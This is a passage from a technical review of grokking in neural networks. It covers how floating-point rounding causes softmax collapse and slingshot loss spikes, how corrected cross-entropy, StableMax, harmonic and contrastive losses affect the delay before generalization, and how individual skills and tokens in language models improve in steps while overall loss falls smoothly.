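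StableMax is also a different training objective. It is equivalent to applying a logarithm to the logits before ordinary softmax, so it changes the shape of the loss as well as its numerical behaviour. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. A cleaner test would keep cross-entropy and only compute it more accurately.

### Slingshots

Training sometimes recovers from collapse. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay. It fit its training data by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen examples began to improve only after step 100,000. During training, the norm of the last layer alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. Each time growth changed to a plateau, the training loss spiked and the network's features, which had hardly moved during the growth phase, changed quickly. They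 named this cycle the slingshot. Without regularization, they saw grokking almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

Slingshots also occurred in image classifiers, but only with certain optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam and its weight-decay variant AdamW. Adam updates a weight by

w ← w − η · a/(√v + ε)

Here, a is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a useful size when gradients are small. But if gradients stay tiny for a long time, the denominator becomes tiny too, and a gradient that suddenly grows then causes a very large step.

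Evidence points to rounding as the cause of slingshots, though Thilak and colleagues had earlier suspected that the weights were entering a sharply curved part of the loss surface. Nanda and colleagues produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. Prieto and colleagues thought collapse might be responsible but left the question open. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) then showed that computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes the spikes, even when the weights stay in 32-bit format.

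They attribute the cycle to gradients that no longer add up to zero. In exact arithmetic, the average of the output weights over all possible answers never changes, because the gradients for the right and wrong answers cancel. After collapse they no longer cancel, so every step pushes this average in the opposite direction to the network's average feature vector. The features then drift away from the output weights. Each drift strengthens the other, and both averages grow exponentially. (The proof assumes an idealized arrangement of the features, which networks tend to approach late in training.) Examples closer to the decision boundary drift faster, until some of their margins fall below 16.6 and the right answer's gradient reappears.

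By then Adam's denominator has shrunk. In a worked estimate, Liu and colleagues take an average gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and a returning gradient of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With a learning rate of 0.001, and running averages that give the newest gradient a weight of 10% in a and 5% in v, the update is

0.001 · (1.46 × 10⁻⁸)/(2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0004

In the actual run, updates to the output layer clustered near ±0.0004 at the spike, compared with about 0.00001 before it. Changing so many weights by this much at once raised the loss back to the level of random guessing. The estimate accounts for the height of the spike but not for how small the updates were beforehand. In that quiet period, a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would give updates of about 0.0002, 20 times the measured size.

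Two further experiments support the explanation. Liu and colleagues subtracted the average gradient from every logit's gradient, so that the gradients again added up to zero, and the spikes disappeared. They also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent once the loss had reached zero, with a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's largest possible step. A spike occurred at about the same time, but the network never recovered. Adam recovers because the spike increases v, which makes the next steps small again.

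Some loss spikes are not caused by rounding errors. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that Adam can have trouble converging even on simple quadratic functions with very small learning rates. When Liu and colleagues trained a narrow network in 32-bit arithmetic, its loss spiked both early and late. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but not the early ones, so changing the precision is a convenient way to tell the two kinds apart.

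### Do the spikes help a network generalize?

On modular division, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy rise in steps, one with each spike, until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. The best-known example of grokking, from Power and colleagues, also used modular division without weight decay, and Thilak and colleagues took their set-up from the same work. Rounding errors that repeatedly pushed the network out of collapse may therefore explain much of the very late generalization in that example.

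Thilak and colleagues tried to test whether grokking depends on the spikes by raising ε. At 10⁻⁵, the spikes disappeared and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a larger ε also slows ordinary learning once gradients are small. For a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes Adam's step almost 800 times smaller. The network may have failed to generalize simply because its weights had almost stopped changing.

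Models trained with weight decay can grok without the spikes. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers did so. Thilak and colleagues reached similar accuracy much sooner by using weight decay, and training stayed stable throughout.

Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a spike depends on whether the network uses layer normalization and weight decay. If it has layer normalization before its output layer and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits. Later steps are then smaller relative to the weights, which is like lowering the learning rate and can help. If weight decay already controls the norm of the weights, spikes only slow learning. With neither, a single spike can destroy much of what the network has learned.

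### Computing the same loss correctly

The fix of Barron and colleagues leaves cross-entropy as it is and changes only the order of the calculation. The exact loss and the right answer's gradient are

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

gradient = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The two expressions for the gradient are mathematically equal. Standard software uses the first, which becomes 1 − 1 = 0 once e⁻ᵐ is too small to change 1 when added to it. The second has e⁻ᵐ in the numerator, so the gradient stays nonzero even if the denominator rounds to 1. For the loss, the new code uses a standard function that computes ln(1 + x) accurately for tiny x. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, the new code correctly computes the right answer's gradient as −3.05 × 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the code works up to a margin of about 88, where e⁻ᵐ itself becomes too small for the format.

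The first published code returned invalid values when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity, which also happens when a transformer hides later words from earlier ones. Maaz found the flaw by testing the code on thousands of random inputs, checking only that the gradients of each softmax output added up to zero. Maaz published a fix, and Barron and colleagues corrected their code. They report that the code they used in their experiments never had the flaw.

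In those experiments, the corrected loss eliminated the slingshot spikes. With it, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 31 with weight decay reached 100% test accuracy in every run and grokked faster on all five seeds than with the standard code. The final accuracy was also more consistent, since the standard code averaged 94.3% with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between seeds.

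The contrast was greater without weight decay. On a task that adds the squares of two numbers modulo 97, the standard and corrected versions of a feed-forward network performed alike until they reached 61% test accuracy. Around step 1,250, the margins reached the 32-bit limit. The standard version's loss spiked and its test accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected version climbed steadily to 85%. On a similar task with cubes, the standard version fell from 60% to 21%. These runs used an ε of 10⁻¹⁶, far below the usual 10⁻⁸. The smaller ε allows Adam to take much larger steps after a period of small gradients, so these drops show how much damage a spike can do but may not be typical.

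Barron and colleagues also compared their fix with StableMax and with Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting the average gradient, which they call zero-sum projection. All runs in this comparison used addition modulo 31, 32-bit arithmetic and weight decay:

| Method | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margin, ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
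| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 13.0 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
| Corrected cross-entropy | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 17.9 | 27.4 | 36.8 |
| Zero-sum projection | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 17.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 3,200 | 5,661 | 6,313 |

Zero-sum projection fails at small ε because it makes the gradients sum to zero again but doesn't restore their sizes. In the three-answer example, the computed gradients are 0, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting their average gives the right answer a gradient of −1.02 × 10⁻⁸, a third of the correct value. With 31 possible answers, that gradient is 1/31 of the correct value, and the margin stalls near 19.

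StableMax avoids collapse, but its probabilities approach 1 so slowly that it needs enormous logits. Its lower accuracy is weaker evidence against it, because the gap is only 2 to 4 points and could be partly chance. Each setting was run with three to five seeds, and StableMax's standard deviations were 2 to 5 points.

Rounding can also create a gradient where there should be none. In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities, and the gradient for each logit is the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's. Standard code computes the two in slightly different ways, so a small difference can remain even when the networks are identical. Barron and colleagues started a student with a perfect teacher's weights, which should have left nothing to learn. In bf16, Adam amplified the rounding errors until the student drifted away from the teacher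 and lost accuracy. With a corrected version of the distillation loss, the student stayed at 100% accuracy.

### Where the margins settle

With rounding out of the way, the margins in the runs with weight decay still stopped growing. Barron and colleagues explain this with the condition for a weight θ to stay constant under AdamW, which is that the normalized gradient and the weight decay cancel:

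g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

While the gradient g is much larger than ε, the first term has a size of about 1, however small g becomes. Adam therefore keeps enlarging the margins at nearly full speed. Once g falls below ε, the term shrinks to about g/ε, and weight decay can balance it at |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The gradients themselves fall in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, so the margin settles near

m ≈ ln(1/ε)

The predicted margins for the three values of ε are 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, close to the measured 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient, so the margins keep rising past these values.

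Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸ therefore takes the margin to 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. At 10⁻⁷ the margin would settle at 16.1, and standard cross-entropy would not spike. At 10⁻¹⁶ it slightly exceeds the 64-bit limit, so standard code begins to fail in 64-bit as well. A constant that most developers never change can determine whether a small network trains steadily or spikes repeatedly. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

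### What accurate arithmetic leaves in place

Accurate arithmetic does not remove ordinary grokking. Barron and colleagues report that two earlier groups, Nanda et al. and Varma et al., used 64-bit arithmetic to limit these errors, and their networks still generalized only long after fitting the training data. On four grokking tasks with weight decay, the corrected loss in 32-bit arithmetic behaved like standard cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic. It removed the spikes and the extra delay they caused, but not the delay from growing logits and slow weight decay.

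When the weight norm was fixed at 15% above its usual value, the transition came from the training objective and the network. Runs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic took similar times to generalize, and Truong found no collapsed examples. At 25% above, rounding caused the transition. Only the 32-bit run generalized in the time allowed, and 31% of its examples had collapsed.

Experiments that compare training objectives need to rule out this second kind of transition, because rounding can make one loss look better than another. On addition modulo 31 with the usual ε, StableMax scored three points higher than standard cross-entropy but almost three points lower than the corrected version. Someone who compared StableMax only with standard cross-entropy could have credited the new objective with an improvement that more accurate arithmetic would also have produced.

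## Do redesigned losses remove the delay, and do they work in large models?

Networks trained with StableMax or with accurately computed cross-entropy still generalize late. Both losses score answers with logits, where a larger logit means a more confident answer, and the network can always lower the loss by increasing the correct answer's logit. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced this score with a distance, which cannot fall below zero.

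### Scoring answers by distance

In an ordinary network, the last layer holds a vector wₖ for each possible answer. The logit is the dot product of wₖ with x, the network's internal representation of the input. Harmonic loss uses the distance dₖ between the two vectors instead, and turns distances into probabilities with an inverse power:

dₖ = ‖wₖ − x‖

pₖ = (1/dₖⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

loss = −ln p(right answer)

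With three possible answers, the first one right, and n = 1:

| Distances to the three vectors | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.571 | 0.560 |
| 10, 20, 40 | 0.571 | 0.560 |
| 0.1, 2, 4 | 0.930 | 0.072 |
| 0.01, 2, 4 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change this loss, so the network can't lower it by enlarging its last-layer vectors and representations together. The loss reaches zero when the representation x equals the right answer's vector, which happens at finite weights. Each vector is then the centre of the examples that share its answer.

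In this example, the gradient also doesn't vanish near the optimum. If d is the distance to the right answer, the loss is ln(1 + 0.75 · d), and its slope approaches 0.75 as d shrinks, whereas the slope of cross-entropy fades exponentially as the margin grows. This advantage depends on the exponent n. Baek and colleagues used n = 1 for small tasks but n = 28 for a language model, roughly the square root of the 768 dimensions of x. In so many dimensions, distances tend to be nearly equal, so a small exponent would give the answers nearly equal probabilities. With n = 28, an answer 10% farther away is 14 times less likely, but the slope fades as d approaches zero.

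Harmonic loss is a less clean test of the training objective than Truong's temperature experiment, because it also changes what the last layer can represent. Baek and colleagues illustrate this with five points, each its own class, one at the origin and the other four around it. An ordinary last layer without constant terms gives every class a logit of zero at the origin, so it can never favor the correct class for the middle point. The harmonic layer places a vector there and drives the loss to almost zero.

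### Results on arithmetic, images and text

Baek and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks and two-layer transformers on five synthetic tasks, including addition modulo 31 and combining permutations. For each of 20 seeds, they recorded when training and test accuracy each passed 90%. Feed-forward networks trained with cross-entropy often generalized long after fitting their training data, while most of those trained with harmonic loss did both at nearly the same time. On modular addition, networks trained with cross-entropy often failed to generalize without weight decay and grokked with strong weight decay, whereas the network trained with harmonic loss generalized quickly. The comparison leaves out runs that never reached 90%, so it doesn't show which loss is more reliable.

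In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues repeated the modular-addition test with other measures of distance. These included cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate. Nearly all of them also removed the delay, so the benefit doesn't require ordinary straight-line distance.

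On images, the results depend heavily on the network. Baek and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the losses in a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits (92.49% against 92.50%). Miller-Golub and colleagues report the following accuracies on photographs:

| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Harmonic, straight-line distance | Harmonic, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
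| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 73.6% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 38.0% | 24.1% | 25.0% |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, does better with harmonic loss, but the small convolutional network loses about a third of its accuracy. A feed-forward network on CIFAR-100 loses more than half, dropping from 26.2% to 11.9% with straight-line distance. The paper still recommends cosine distance as the most reliable all-round choice, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, at least for small networks.

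The language-model experiments are larger but provide no evidence about sudden gains. Baek and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, with 128 million weights, for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on held-out text was 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy, a difference of about 1% in the probability given to the average token. The harmonic run also used a learning rate ten times higher, so even this small gain may not come from the loss function. In the largest model Miller-Golub and colleagues trained, a GPT-style model with 2 billion weights, the loss curves for cross-entropy and two harmonic variants nearly coincided. Those two variants, "Euclidean" and "Minkowski with p = 2", use the same distance by definition. Yet the paper reports different strengths for them on a smaller Qwen model, so some of its differences between losses must come from implementation, settings or chance.

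Harmonic loss can therefore train a fairly large language model about as well as cross-entropy. Neither group checked whether particular skills appeared earlier, later or more gradually.

### Adding the right structure, or the wrong one

Harmonic loss encourages examples with the same answer to cluster together. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether it matters which examples cluster. Howe kept cross-entropy and added a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of chosen pairs of examples together and pushes all others apart:

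objective = cross-entropy + λ · contrastive loss

The network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table, with a weight decay of 1. Howe compared three ways of grouping the examples:

- True structure: examples belong together if they have the same a + b modulo 97, which is the answer.
- Sibling structure: examples belong together if they have the same a − b modulo 97. This is wrong for addition, but a network can represent it with the same periodic features.
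- Shuffled structure: the groups are random, with the same sizes as in the true structure, so the network can only memorize them.

In a fourth set of runs, Howe used no contrastive loss and rescaled the weights at every step to the norm recorded in a matching true-structure run. This tests whether the contrastive loss works only by changing the weight norm, which it raises from about 50 to between 105 and 150.

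| Condition | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs | Median epochs to generalize | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| True structure, λ = 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| True structure, λ = 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| True structure, λ = 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Sibling structure | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Shuffled structure | 0 of 20 | over 50,000 | none |
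| Copied weight norm | 0 of 15 | over 50,000 | none |

Adding the true-structure loss to cross-entropy made the timing of generalization less predictable, and the median run was slower at all three strengths of the added loss. The fastest run with the added loss generalized 2.75 times sooner than the same seed did with cross-entropy alone. But eight of the 30 runs with the added loss stalled, while every run with cross-entropy alone succeeded. Even at λ = 1, only six of ten seeds improved.

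Howe attributes the stalls to a race between the useful clusters and the growing weight norm, and tested this by holding the norm at 45 while keeping the true-structure contrastive loss. All ten seeds then generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the baseline speed, the fastest within 850 epochs. Truong and colleagues had already found that a low norm alone greatly shortens the delay. The structure's share of the speedup is unknown because this comparison has no run with the norm held at 45 and the contrastive loss removed.

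### Why small logits are not enough

Truong's feed-forward networks generalized sooner when their logits were smaller, but small logits were not enough in Howe's shuffled runs. The contrastive loss kept the softmax probabilities in these runs moderate, with about 60–70% on the favoured answer, yet none of the runs generalized. The true-structure and sibling runs had similarly moderate probabilities, and most of them generalized.

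The results probably differ because the objectives reward different features. Both a + b and a − b can be computed from the periodic features that modular addition needs, whereas random groups require memorization. In a companion paper, Howe instead grouped numbers by size, a coherent rule that periodic features express poorly, and only one of 15 runs generalized. Logit size may therefore determine how quickly a network moves toward a general solution, but not whether the objective favours it.

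The shuffled loss also gives the network a second task that competes with the first, and at λ = 1 this delayed even the fitting of the training data to between 10,000 and 15,000 epochs. The result shows that small logits are not enough to remove the delay, but they may still help.

The copied-norm runs are harder to interpret because rounding may have stopped them. Their logit scale grew to about 10,000, and their softmax probabilities came close to 1. Howe reasonably takes this as evidence that the contrastive loss does more than change the norm, but logits that large can easily cause softmax collapse in 32-bit arithmetic. The runs therefore don't show what a high norm would do in exact arithmetic.

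A structural loss also requires the developer to know the skill's structure in advance. The labels provide that structure for modular addition, but a developer worried about an unforeseen ability has no such labels.

### Speeding up the slow directions

The delay can also shrink without any change to the loss. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, by Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), changes the update rule. The gradient of a layer is a matrix G, which one can break down into independent directions with different strengths, called singular values. Their method keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1:

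G̃ = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) · G

If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times faster along the first. Test accuracy lags when the first is enough to fit the training data but the second is needed to generalize. If the strengths are made equal, the network learns both at the same pace. In two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, this avoided the long plateau seen with ordinary gradient descent, but test accuracy still rose quickly, becoming high after only a few epochs.

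The method is closely related to Muon, an optimizer that equalizes a running average of the gradients. Developers already use Muon to pretrain large language models, but Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob don't report whether skills emerge differently under it.

### Why logits grow in a language model

Making the logits ever larger keeps lowering the cross-entropy only once the model gets every training answer right. Language-model pretraining doesn't reach that point, because the model sees most text about once and many next words are inherently uncertain. GPT-2 small's cross-entropy of 3.159, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for the actual next token. The pressure to keep increasing the logits should therefore be much weaker in pretraining.

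Logits still grow in large models, but *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the optimizer. The gradients cancel across the vocabulary, but Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the updates no longer cancel and the average logit drifts. In exact arithmetic the drift is harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

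In low precision, a common offset in the logits does matter, because it can use up the precision needed to tell tokens apart. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should get a probability of 14.2%. But between 128 and 256, the 16-bit bf16 format can represent only whole numbers, so 128.5 becomes 128 and the token's probability falls to 9.1%, the same as each of the others.

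Chen and colleagues trained language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights, mostly at unusually high learning rates to provoke instability. Some runs appeared stable for most of training and then diverged permanently. The 28-million-weight models diverged earliest when the output layer's weights and calculations were both in bf16, later when only the calculations were, and not at all in 32-bit format. Barron and colleagues' corrected cross-entropy postponed the divergence but did not prevent it, because the damage occurs while the network computes the logits, before the loss is calculated.

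This is a different problem from grokking. Chen and colleagues also point out that Liu and colleagues' study of slingshots found abnormal logit growth in GPT training but no slingshot spikes. That fits Barron and colleagues' remark that extreme margins are uncommon at scale.

### What the standard logit controls limit

Large models already use several methods of keeping logits small, which might seem to make them a ready-made test of the grokking results. The best known is z-loss, which Google introduced with PaLM. It adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

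objective = cross-entropy + λ · (ln Z)², with Z = Σₖ exp(zₖ) and λ = 0.0001

The z-loss penalty is zero when the exponentials of the logits add up to 1. A network can achieve this by shifting all its logits by the same amount, without becoming less confident. For example, logits of 20, 10 and 0 have ln Z ≈ 20. Subtracting 20 from each gives 0, −10 and −20, which have the same probabilities, the same margin of about 10 and almost no penalty. So z-loss controls the common offset that causes rounding trouble in bf16, but it doesn't directly oppose the growing margins that slow generalization in small networks. The same is true of centring, Stollenwerk and colleagues' alternative, which subtracts the average output vector from every output vector after each step.

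Logit soft-capping does limit margins, though loosely. It replaces each logit z with

c · tanh(z/c)

so that every logit stays between −c and c. Google's Gemma 2 uses c = 30 for its output logits and c = 50 inside its attention layers, according to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026). With c = 30 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the margin can still reach about 49, three times the 32-bit limit for softmax collapse.

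Query-key normalization acts on a different softmax, the one attention layers use to decide how much information to take from each earlier token. This decision is based on attention scores, each computed from the product of two vectors called a query and a key. Normalizing these vectors keeps the attention scores from growing too large, but does not limit the output logits. All of Chen and colleagues' models used query-key normalization, and some still diverged.

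The evidence for these controls concerns training stability. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million weights at seven learning rates and measured how far, on average, the final loss exceeded its best value. For the largest model, the average excess was 0.412 without any control, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.073 with soft-capping and 0.061 with centring. In Chen and colleagues' 28-million-weight models, z-loss and centring prevented divergence on all five seeds. Neither group tracked when individual skills appeared, so the widespread use of these methods isn't evidence that they make gains more gradual. The closest equivalent of Truong's experiment would be to train a language model at several softmax temperatures and track its skills throughout training.

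### Does grokking happen in large language models?

Removing the delay would help large models only if they grok, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that they mostly don't. They note that grokking typically occurs on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme with more data. On other kinds of data, researchers have usually had to produce it by making the initial weights far too large. Attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. They conclude that grokking is not a practical concern for training frontier models, though it remains useful for testing general theories of learning.

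Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, offer a possible exception. They report grokking in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy rose from 73.7% at an early checkpoint to 80.7% after about 500,000 steps. But the early network classified only 79% of one large part of its training images correctly, so it had not yet fit them. The later accuracy is also below the 84.3% that Miller-Golub and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached with ordinary cross-entropy. Liang and Li use grokking to study how networks forget selected data, and don't recommend such long training in practice.

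Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the most direct claim about language models in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They examined ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights that saw its training text roughly once. They counted a piece of text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each snapshot to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. When they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, which they call local grokking. They found no point at which the whole model suddenly generalized.

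Two features of the method weaken this conclusion. First, Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the snapshot at which the model began answering them correctly and did so from then on. Accuracy within such a group has to rise at that snapshot, so a jump would appear even if the model's overall ability improved steadily. Second, as they acknowledge, the model can reach a low loss on a text before training on it, in which case the supposed memorization is already a form of generalization. Their results do suggest that benchmark scores can keep improving after the loss on related text has stopped falling, which is a weaker finding than grokking. With only ten snapshots, they also cannot tell how long any rise lasted.

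*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could become relevant if developers run out of new text and respond by training much longer on the same data. Repetition would let a model fit more of its training text almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many passes creates similar conditions, and testing whether temperature or harmonic loss changes when a skill appears would take less compute there.

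### Which properties researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest on delay in small networks and weakest on rise width, because none of the experiments with redesigned losses compared it. When researchers tested an intervention in a large language model, they measured overall loss, accuracy or stability.

| Intervention | Delay | Rise width | Spread between seeds | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
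| Stronger weight decay | Shorter, up to a limit | Shorter in ridge regression; not measured in networks | Falls roughly in proportion to the delay | Small transformer |
| Lower, fixed weight norm | Up to 19 times shorter | Not measured | Not compared | Small transformer |
| Higher softmax temperature | Up to 4.7 times shorter | Not measured | Not compared | Small transformer |
| Squared error on logits | About 4 to 6 times shorter, but other settings differed | Not measured | Less sensitive to starting weights on standard benchmarks | Standard language, speech and vision models (accuracy only) |
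| Orthogonal gradient | Nearly removed | At most 400 steps; not compared | Not compared | GPT-2 small (accuracy only) |
| StableMax | Remains | Not measured | Final accuracy varies about as much | One-layer transformer |
| Corrected cross-entropy | Shorter where rounding had lengthened it | Not measured | Final accuracy more consistent | Small language model (stability only) |
| Harmonic loss | Shortened or removed | Not measured | Not quantified | 2 billion weights (overall performance only) |
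| Contrastive loss, true structure | Up to 2.75 times shorter, but 8 of 30 runs stalled | Not measured | Wider | One-layer transformer |
| Egalitarian Gradient Descent | Nearly removed | Not measured | Not compared | Small transformer |
| z-loss | Not measured | Not measured | All five seeds stable | PaLM, 540 billion weights (stability only) |

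## Why do language models gain skills in jumps while their loss falls smoothly?

A language model's training loss usually falls steadily enough that developers can extrapolate it to larger models, even though many individual abilities improve in jumps. If the loss averages over many such jumps, a training objective could produce a smooth loss curve without making any ability improve more gradually.

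### How many jumps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. The share of predictions that need the k-th skill falls as a power of k:

pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

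If every prediction depends on exactly one skill, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls roughly as 1/n^α after the model has learned n skills. For training on fresh data, another assumption is that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Suppose that α = 1 and that the first skill takes 1,000 steps to learn. Each prediction has a loss of 1 until the network learns the skill required for that prediction, and 0 afterwards.

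| Skill | Predictions that need it | Step at which it arrives | Average loss afterwards | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 1,000 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 2nd | 15.2% | 4,000 | 0.240 | 39% |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 9,000 | 0.173 | 28% |
| 10th | 0.61% | 100,000 | 0.058 | 10% |
| 100th | 0.006% | 10,000,000 | 0.006 | 1% |

The model learns each skill in a single jump, but the later jumps barely affect the average loss. Between the 10th and the 100th skill, a hundred times more training cuts the loss about tenfold, and the loss curve looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes.

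Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 tasks to fit these assumptions. In each task, the network received 100 random bits and had to work out whether three particular bits included an odd number of 1s. The task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, and each task required a network of roughly some minimum size.

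Their evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

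Even if skills are discrete, we can't tell from the average loss when each one will arrive. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It considers an alternative, the domino model, in which learning n skills takes time proportional to n. In the example above, the 100th skill would then arrive at step 100,000 instead of step 10 million. Loss follows a power law in both models, but with different exponents.

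### Individual tokens improve in steps

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such jumps in much larger training runs. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly measured its loss on individual tokens of held-out text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

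Here τ is the token's learning time, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its sharpness. The drop takes 4.4/λ to go from 10% to 90% complete, so the fit gives a rise width for every token.

The fitted drops had similar shapes but very different learning times. The median drop on tokens of computer code was about 13% narrower than the overall median, and the median drop on English factual text was about 18% wider. Drops came early for books, papers and general web text, later for mathematics, and later still for reasoning and code. They also came late for rare tokens and tokens that depend on distant context. Learning times roughly followed a power law, with many early and ever fewer later.

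Wang and colleagues gave every token's loss curve the same shape, keeping only the differences in when each token was learned, and could still reproduce how fast the average loss fell. This also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model, in more than 110 runs with up to 6 billion weights. The result supports the idea that the distribution of learning times produces the smooth curve. It is weaker evidence that the individual drops are abrupt, because a gentle S-curve (one with a small λ) also fits a slow decline.

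They also used the learning times to speed up training, without changing the loss function. For steps 2,000 to 3,800, they gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a reference model had learned in that interval. Validation loss fell 11% faster. This changes when learning events happen, but there is no sign that it makes any single event more gradual.

### The same skill arrives at different times

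*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, tracks specific skills instead of tokens. The researchers used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. The published checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart and run to step 143,000. They gave each model a prompt with one correct next token and looked for the first checkpoint where the model gave that token the highest probability.

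They tested four skills:

- copying the last item of a repeated string
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another

Each skill appeared at very different times across seeds, but on average it appeared earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at the copying task, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. These results match the split between successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues found in small transformers, and also show that successful runs differ in when they succeed.

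The correct token's probability rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so most of the rise took no more than about 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of training. Softmax can turn a steady improvement into an S-shaped curve, but hardly one this steep. If the correct token's logit margin rose steadily from −10 to 10 over the whole run, its probability would take 22% of the run to climb from 10% to 90%.

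Performance on different prompts for the same skill also jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts will rise more gradually than performance on any single prompt.

Wang and colleagues report the opposite about timing. In their examples, the loss on the same token dropped at a similar point in three runs with different seeds. Both results may be right, because Wang and colleagues used a larger model and ordinary text, whereas the Pythia prompts test skills that the smallest models can barely learn. The Pythia results are the more relevant warning for abilities that a model can barely learn.

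### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

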